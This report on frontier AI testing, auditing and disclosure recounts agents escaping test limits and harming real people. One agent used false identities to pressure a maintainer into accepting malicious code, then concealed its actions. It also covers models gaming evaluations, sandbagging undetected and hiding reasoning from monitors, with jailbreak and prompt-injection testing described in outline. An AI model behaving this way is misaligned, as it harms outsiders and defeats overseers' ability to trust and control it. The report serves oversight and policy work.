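Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. A tester who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly measuring luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, a tester might look closely at 4, tune prompts and settings on 150, and keep 46 unseen for the final score. The network considers tuning on the final questions to be among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

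Test results also depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a cyber task in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer could honestly report either figure. The 89% matters to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, while the 20% matters to a customer who needs the right answer the first time. Guidance on dangerous capabilities should ask developers to report both figures.

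Computing budgets have a similar effect. Evaluators usually cap the computation an agent may use on a task. AISI found in 2026 that raising this cap changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be improving. Results are therefore hard to interpret without the budget, so developers should state it along with the number of attempts, the tools, the level of reasoning effort, and whether the safeguards were on.

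*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that a completed task conclusively establishes that the capability is present, so test results give a lower bound on what a model can do. That is right only if the model did the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may look up the answers online, disable a check that it is failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Its score then overstates the ability under test, though the cheating may reveal another ability worth knowing about. The practical remedy is to read the transcripts, using software to search them when there are too many for people to read.

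### Testing safeguards, deciding and retesting

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards when they measure its capabilities, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They need a separate test with the safeguards on, to see whether an attacker could still use a dangerous capability. In February 2025 AISI published principles for this second kind of test and a template that developers could fill in.

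The result of a safeguard test depends heavily on who attacks. Testing with old jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) mostly shows whether the developer has fixed them. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, against even the best-defended systems. Guidance should therefore ask how long the attackers worked, how skilled they were, whether they could use automated tools, and whether they could change their approach after seeing what the model blocked.

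The company then compares the results with its threshold. OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI may not sell a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether they do. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company can't reduce the risk.

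Preregistration, which NAAIMES borrows from other sciences, would limit that freedom. Researchers who preregister agree on their methods and objectives before they collect any data. Before testing, a developer could likewise record its tests, its threshold and the action that each result would trigger. It could still change the plan, but it would have to explain why.

Developers should repeat safety tests after any significant change, such as more training, a new tool, a longer time limit or a weaker filter. Even if the model hasn't changed, an old test may underestimate what it can do once someone finds a better prompting method or computing becomes cheaper. Guidance should therefore recommend both a list of triggers for retesting and a fixed interval between tests.

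### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team tries 300 times to get a prohibited answer out of a model and never succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would make 300 clean attempts even less likely.

If *n* attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a failure.

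Even this bound depends on several assumptions:

- **The attempts are independent.** If the team ran 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, it has really made 30 attempts. The bound is then about 10%.
- **The attempts resemble real use.** Tests in English may reveal little about how the model answers in Swahili.
- **The team notices every failure.** If its automatic grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.
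- **The model behaves the same way in the test as in use.**

Attackers who adapt violate the second assumption because they change a prompt until it works, then reuse it or pass it on, rather than choosing prompts at random. A safeguard that fails on one prompt in a million protects very well against ordinary users but hardly at all against someone who has found that prompt. For deliberate attacks, the effort it took to break the safeguard is therefore more informative than the share of attempts that failed.

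The last assumption fails when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more attempts only measure its behaviour under test more precisely. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems) identified the institute by name. It also inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report when a model writes in its reasoning that it thinks it is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and researchers don't yet know how to measure how often that happens.

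A test that finds no failures can still rule out a high failure rate under similar conditions, and a large test can rule out a fairly low one. Guidance should ask developers to report the number of distinct attempts and the upper bound on the failure rate, instead of just "no failures found".

### Testing before the model is finished

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to test models before release. That was reasonable when a model could do little harm until customers had it. By 2026, companies were giving unreleased models tools and long tasks, so a model could do harm well before its developer decided whether to release it.

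AISI addressed this on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI thinks recent progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. It wants to work with developers and others on technical practices that could later feed into formal standards. It said explicitly that it did not want to mandate requirements, so for now its advice is voluntary, like the 2023 guidance. British MPs want more, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training, internal use and containment among the gaps in the UK's present arrangements.

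The US government addressed one part of the problem in the same month. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. The agencies write "super intelligence" where older guidance has "AI", but their definition of an agent would fit many systems already in use.

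The central term is "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition covers incidents during development, testing and use, even if they don't affect outsiders. The agencies also define near-misses, which are useful to count because a developer can learn from a failure that somebody happened to catch.

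Guidance could ask developers to test a model at set points during training, again before their own staff may use it, and again before anyone gives it internet access or lets it work unsupervised for long periods. The later tests can be larger, but an early test may be the only chance to find a problem before the model can act on it.

### Agents that acted outside the test

Several incidents in 2026 showed that testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed one on 27 July. According to *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), a blog post by the email-security firm Paubox, OpenAI was running a cyber benchmark in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. The models found a way to reach the internet and identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely source of information about the benchmark.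 *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (uktech.news, 2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped test conditions and hacked various organisations.

AISI's own case is the best documented. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had also left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it too. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

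The gravest case involved an open-source project into which an agent tried to slip malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

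AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. Nobody had told them to deceive people either. AISI attributes what they did to several causes. The task was hard, and errors in the instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so better instructions alone would probably not have been enough.

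AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. This complicates the usual worry that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. A model that mistakes real people for part of a fictional exercise might treat them worse.

A small number of runs without unsanctioned actions is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the five other models combined. By the 3/*n* rule, those 44 runs are consistent with a rate as high as about 7%, which is above the 3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. They therefore don't show that the five models are less prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts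 it had left behind.

### What testers changed

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing.

The first change was to internet access. Testers now have to justify giving an agent access, and finer controls limit what it can reach. In the US, NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also recommend single-use computing infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. Tight limits on access to public websites might have stopped AISI's agents from leaving accounts for one another.

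AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. In July, its security staff had noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and ended all runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise told uktech.news that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents showed detection after the fact would not be enough.

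The third change is in how tests are designed. AISI now checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, and assumes that a capable agent may try others. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian guidance from November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials, limited permissions and practice runs of the emergency shutdown. NIST, NSA and CISA still want testers to state a task's limits clearly, which takes very little effort, but they too combine this with technical controls.

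Containment makes a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may score lower than an attacker's agent would, which could lead the developer to choose safeguards that are too weak. Testers can make the test somewhat more realistic by building copies of websites and simulating people for the agent to interact with. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on shared software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations put no outsiders at risk, but a model that recognises one may behave differently than it would on the open internet.

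## Who should check a developer's safety claims?

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. An outsider can check that work by testing the model again or by finding out what the developer did.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Some safety claims are about a model, and others are about the company's conduct. A checker can test the claim "Our model gives novices little help with biological weapons" by running the model. The evidence for "We finished our biology tests before our staff could use the model" is in the company's logs, so prompting the model can't confirm it. Specialists usually call a check on the model an evaluation and a check on the company's conduct an audit, though press reports often use "audit" for both.

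An evaluation and an audit of the same release can reach different conclusions. Suppose an evaluator finds that the model falls well short of the company's biology threshold, while an auditor finds that staff had been using it for two weeks before anyone ran the tests. The procedure failed even though the model turned out to be harmless, and the next model may be more dangerous. A company can also follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because the framework's threshold is too high. Guidance should recommend both checks and have each checker state which one it did.

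Auditors rarely read every record, so it matters who chooses the ones they read. Suppose a company made 60 decisions in a year to give people access to a new model, and skipped a required test in three of them. An auditor who reads 15 of the 60 files at random has a 41% chance of missing all three. If the company picks the 15 files, a clean audit is almost no evidence that it ran the required tests. Guidance should ask that the auditor choose the records and report how many there were in total.

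### Levels of access

| What the checker gets | What the checker can do | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Use the product as a customer does | How the model and its filters respond together on that day |
| An interface with safeguards reduced | Test the underlying model, ideally with its full reasoning visible | What an attacker could get from the model after beating the filters |
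| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether modest training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals |
| The weights | Run the model on secure computers and study its internal processing | Whether the tested and released versions are identical; some evidence about backdoors |
| Internal records | Read test logs, incident reports and release decisions | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
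| Staff | Interview people and watch decisions as they happen | Why the company departed from a procedure, and what nobody wrote down |

A checker needs the company's records as well as access to the model. The weights don't show when the company ran its tests, and a checker with only the records must trust the scores in them. Anyone can repeat a test run through the public interface, but it is the weakest basis for a claim about capability, since a refusal may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked the answer.

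The widest access now under discussion would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they can verify safety practices. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. They could see choices made during training, well before there is a release to test. But after a year in the same office, they may come to share the company's assumptions. Fixed-term postings would help, as would a right to report concerns to someone outside the company.

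### Four kinds of checker

| | Developer's separate team | Hired auditor | Independent research evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract allows, often records and staff | Usually an interface, sometimes more by agreement | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Strong on procedures, uneven on models | Strong on models, less used to auditing companies | Strong on models; can use classified information |
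| Independence | Weak | Moderate, since it wants the contract renewed | Fairly strong, but it needs the developer's cooperation | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Donors and grants, sometimes developers | Taxpayers |
| Who sees the findings | Management, and the public if the company publishes | Developer, and others if the contract allows | Often the public, within agreed limits | Developer and government; the public sees what they release |

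A developer needs its own team for daily work because nobody else can look at every version of a model. The team should report to the board or the chief executive, not to whoever is responsible for the launch date. But outsiders have little reason to take the team's word, so at least one of the other checkers has to look at its work.

Only a government institute can compare a model's answers on biological, nuclear and cyber risks with secret knowledge of real threats, but it is also exposed to politics. Kahn reports in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the director of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. People who understand frontier models have often learned about them at frontier companies, so a government that excludes anyone who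 has worked at one will have trouble staffing its institute. Disclosure and a waiting period seem more workable than a ban.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find and to learn how the other company's model works. They would therefore be more useful for suggesting tests than for judging whether a model is safe.

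A checker can do little if the company is free to ignore a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a requirement to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibility.

### US government testing since 2024

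CAISI made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, covering testing and research with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow classified testing. Few outside researchers get conditions this good. But the agreements' stated purposes are information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government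 of AI capabilities and international competition. They do not include informing the public, and an outsider can learn that CAISI has tested a company's models without learning the results.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a separate process for hacking ability. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describe how it was meant to work:

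1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability and a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

The government therefore gets access before the first favoured customers, not just before the public launch. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the terms, and offering none would break no rule. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that developers may help choose the trusted partners, and quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

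On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems, a White House official said the framework was final. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the text or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview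 that big companies received.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Published hacking tests could end up in training data, and developers could then tune their models to the questions. But these risks don't justify hiding the timetable, the list of people who receive the results, or what happens after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to strengthen the order, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on institutional faith instead of verifiable evidence. While the framework stays secret, the public has to take the government's word as well as the companies'.

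Companies also had reasons to cooperate that are not in the order. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to government-vetted partners. Sharing a model was still legally voluntary, but a company that had watched this happen would likely see some risk in refusing.

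### AISI and the developers' consent

AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and only legislation could change that. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, but say its way of working is under threat because it depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, more than half the longest testing window in the US framework.

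A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It might not have settled the September episode, because one government would have been demanding access while another asked the company to wait. It would help more when a company refuses access on its own.

Relying on a developer's consent can also affect what an institute finds and publishes. A company may share the models it expects to do well and withhold others, and an institute that needs access to the next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. Developers could make selective sharing visible by stating, for every release, whether a government institute had access, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

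A dispute about Google in 2025 shows why the dates matter. Google, which had signed the Seoul commitments, opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published a model card only weeks later. Critics asked whether AISI or any other outside body had tested the model before its release, while Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. That September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that some in civil society worried Google DeepMind was failing to meet those commitments by releasing models in a novel way. The company continued to share models with testing bodies in the US and UK, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

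The disagreement was thus largely about timing and the word "release". If a public experiment doesn't count as a release, a company can honestly promise to test before release and still let millions of people use an untested model. The Seoul text asks for outside testing only "as appropriate", which makes a breach even harder to prove. Guidance could prevent most of this by defining release as the first day anyone other than staff and appointed testers can use the model. The developer would then publish that date beside the dates outside testing began and ended.

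### When the audited company pays

An auditor that reports a serious failure may lose the client. If a developer pays an audit firm $3 million a year and the firm expects to keep the contract for ten more years, a harsh report puts about $30 million of income at risk. Concern for its reputation gives the firm a reason to be strict, but only if outsiders can eventually find out that an audit was lenient, which they seldom can when the findings are confidential.

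Rotating the firms that check a developer reduces the money each firm has at stake. If a firm's contract runs for three years and can't be renewed, the firm has no renewal to protect. It may still hope for consulting work, so the contract should bar it from consulting for the developer for some years after the contract ends. But each new firm needs time to learn how the developer works, and few firms know enough about frontier models to take a turn.

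Having a third party assign auditors deals with the problem more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would choose each auditor from an approved list and pay it, so a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for being strict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest part of such a system for Britain, where AISI would help set the requirements and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. Their proposal is mainly for government purchasing, but a list of certified firms would be useful here too. The conflict of interest would move to the assigning body, though, if developers controlled it.

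Publishing audit reports makes the other remedies easier to judge. A useful report states what the auditor examined, what it found, how the company responded, and which records or people the auditor asked to see but couldn't. Refusals are worth including because they are easy to report and the company will find them hard to explain away. Details that would help an attacker can go in a confidential annex for the government.

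A company can accept all of these terms by contract, without waiting for a law. The terms deserve attention now because the White House accord includes a promise of auditors for December 2026 and some US states will require audits.

### A standards body for the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would set standards, test models and encourage outside auditors. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

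The new body would set benchmark scores that define a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. The body would first consult developers on the tests and later write its own, which developers would not see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board.

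Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea, and so did even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes tech regulation. FINRA's own history is less encouraging. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, considers its fines so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG, a firm that advises on securities litigation, found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokers as restricted in its first year with the power to do so, although SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG's business gives it a reason to be critical, but others can check its count because it used public information.

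Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on US aviation regulation, that could block a release immediately. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with companies that volunteer, but asks for a precise route to mandatory rules and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's essay gives a condition for moving to mandatory rules but no date, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether the condition had been met.

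By late September, the plan no longer included government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead on their own and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

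This is a large change, because an overseer is the main protection against a body that favours the firms paying for it. Without one, the founders would write the standards for their own models and certify the auditors who check those models. The planners have not settled the membership either. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round will probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, and that some in the industry fear a new barrier to entry. The working group also disagrees about whether the authority should run tests itself, since CAISI already does some of this work but may lack the resources to do all of it.

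The authority would reportedly support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify the terms of earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. These functions do not include requiring members to fix what an auditor finds, which Bogen considers necessary, and the planners have not said what the authority could do to a member that refused.

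## What should developers publish, and what may they keep back?

Most people outside a company will never see its test logs or an auditor's confidential notes, so what they know about a model's safety depends largely on what the developer publishes. Good disclosure lets outsiders check the company's claims, helps users choose between models, and lets developers learn from one another. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* adds that consumers need disclosure to seek redress when a model has harmed them.

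No single document does all of this well, so guidance should ask for several.

| Document | When to publish it | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before testing, and again at each revision | Compare the company's decisions with its own rules |
| System card | On the day of release | Examine the evidence about one model, or compare models |
| Specification of intended behaviour | By the day of release, with later changes marked | Tell whether a strange answer is a fault or a policy |
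| Incident report | Soon after the incident, with updates | Avoid the same failure |
| Notice of internal use | When staff start using a model stronger than any the company has released | Learn that the model exists and what protects it |

### The minimum content of a system card

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined the disclosures of 13 companies. Most published some tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A long card can therefore still leave out what a reader needs most. A useful minimum has seven items:

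1. The version of the model that each test used, and whether customers get the same one.
2. The methods, including the number of tasks, a sample task, the grader, and any overlap with the training data.
3. The effort made to draw out the model's abilities, such as tools, attempts, computing budget and hours of expert work.
4. The results, with the number of trials and a margin of uncertainty.
5. The safeguards, both those active during each test and those in the product.
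6. The outside testers, with their dates, their access, and whether they could publish without the company's approval.
7. The reasons for release, including which results would have stopped it.

The version matters because one model can reach customers in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards against some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal rate measured on Fable may not hold for Mythos.

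Companies seem to find the last item hardest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these cards, quotes biology results from Anthropic's November card for the next version. In one trial, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high the numbers would have to be to change it.

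The same trial shows why the card should report uncertainty. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 93%. The next model could score noticeably higher or lower by chance alone.

### Reading the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

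The tests of known jailbreaks meet several items on the list. OpenAI ran them without its production safeguards, so they measure the model alone. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to refuse familiar attacks. The results have 95% confidence intervals. Readers can judge this design from the description, but to check the scores they would need the prompts and a version of Astra without the production safeguards.

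Readers need some arithmetic to interpret other scores. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% before. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But if every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. OpenAI's reporting on multi-turn jailbreaks is more informative because it plots the model's success rate against the number of attempts the attacker gets, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

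Some findings change how readers should interpret others. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour was harder to detect. Readers cannot separate the two explanations using the summary alone.

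OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This matters little for the cyber result, because OpenAI had already placed Astra at its highest level, but it would matter more where a company relies on a low score to conclude that a model is safe. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding, because outsiders could hardly have discovered it through the public product.

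In the chapter on internal use, OpenAI also acknowledges that it paused workloads that did not yet comply with its new safeguards. These were encryption of the weights, universal monitoring, and alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. Some work with these models had therefore begun before the full safeguards were in place. The chapter gives no dates, and readers can't tell from it how long this lasted or how many people had access.

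The card names a few outside organisations that could say, if their agreements allow it, whether OpenAI described their findings fairly. It has sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and another on AISI's work on monitoring. The security company Gray Swan helped test prompt injection. But an auditor would have to look at the logs to confirm that OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra, as it says it does.

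OpenAI has corrected the card in a public, dated change log. On 9 September it added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it replaced some health scores because it had configured the tests wrongly. Anyone who read the card only at launch would have seen the wrong scores, so guidance should ask developers to keep a similar log and show the old figures beside the new.

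### Specifications of intended behaviour

A test shows how a model behaved, but not whether its developer intended that behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to discuss a banned pesticide with a farmer. The refusal could be a training fault or a deliberate policy, and the farmer would need a different remedy in each case. A model specification, or model spec, describes how the developer intends the model to behave.

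Developers in several countries now publish model specs, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write them. Their paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 9 November, gives developers a taxonomy of specs and advice on writing a spec and putting it into practice. The advice on practice matters because a well-written spec is of little use if nobody trains or tests the model against it. The paper also lists eight open problems and makes recommendations to governments and civil society as well as companies.

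The EU code of practice supplies a concrete minimum. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories must describe four things in their reports on a model:

- the principles it should follow
- how it should rank them, for example when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation)
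- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt itself

This leaves open which system prompts to publish and how detailed the "principles" should be. One model may run under thousands of prompts, most written by business customers, and the principles could take ten lines or a hundred pages. GovAI's answer depends on what the EU's AI Office needs to assess the company's safeguards. The public's needs are a little different. A sensible public minimum would be the system prompts of the developer's own main products and a spec detailed enough for two readers to agree on whether a given answer broke it. The system card should then report how often the model departed from the spec.

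### Incidents and models that stay inside

Incident reports are most useful to other developers, who may be about to make the same mistake. A report should identify the model and its safeguards, when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, who was affected, the probable cause and what has changed since. AISI's account of its agents' unsanctioned actions is a good example because it gives the total number of runs, which was 122. Readers need the total to judge how common a problem is, since ten bad runs out of 122 would be a much higher rate than ten out of 10,000.

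A company that voluntarily reports its incidents risks news coverage that makes it look less safe than a company that stays silent. Guidance can reduce this disadvantage by asking every developer to report on the same dates, using shared definitions such as those that US agencies published for control incidents and near-misses. A developer with nothing to report would say so, and an auditor could check that statement against the developer's records. Urgent warnings shouldn't wait for the common date. The people affected and the government need to know within days, as some state laws already require for certain incidents, but a full public account can wait until the company has fixed the flaw.

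Industry practice on what to publish and what to withhold is still forming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers incident response and disclosure separately from the safeguards meant to prevent incidents.

Models that only staff use are a bigger gap. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad access. OpenAI's September card reported tests of this kind, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a chapter on internal deployment. But readers get these chapters only when the model goes on sale, so a model that a company uses for a year and never sells might never have a card.

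A short notice could fill the gap by giving the date staff first had access to the model, the risk thresholds it had reached or might have reached, the safeguards in force and any outside testers. It would not need to include the model's name, design or benchmark scores. Rivals would still learn that a stronger model existed, which may be useful to them, so a company could reasonably notify the government first and the public some weeks later.

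### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of what companies publish is an annual index by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other universities. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the 100 indicators cover disclosure about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and tests, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers collect and score each company's disclosures, then discuss the results with the company. If a company submits no report, they gather the information themselves. In 2025 they used an AI agent to help with the search and reviewed everything it found.

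| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The mean changed both times partly because the method changed. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, so the rise reflected real disclosure, though the researchers had prompted it. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place at 14.

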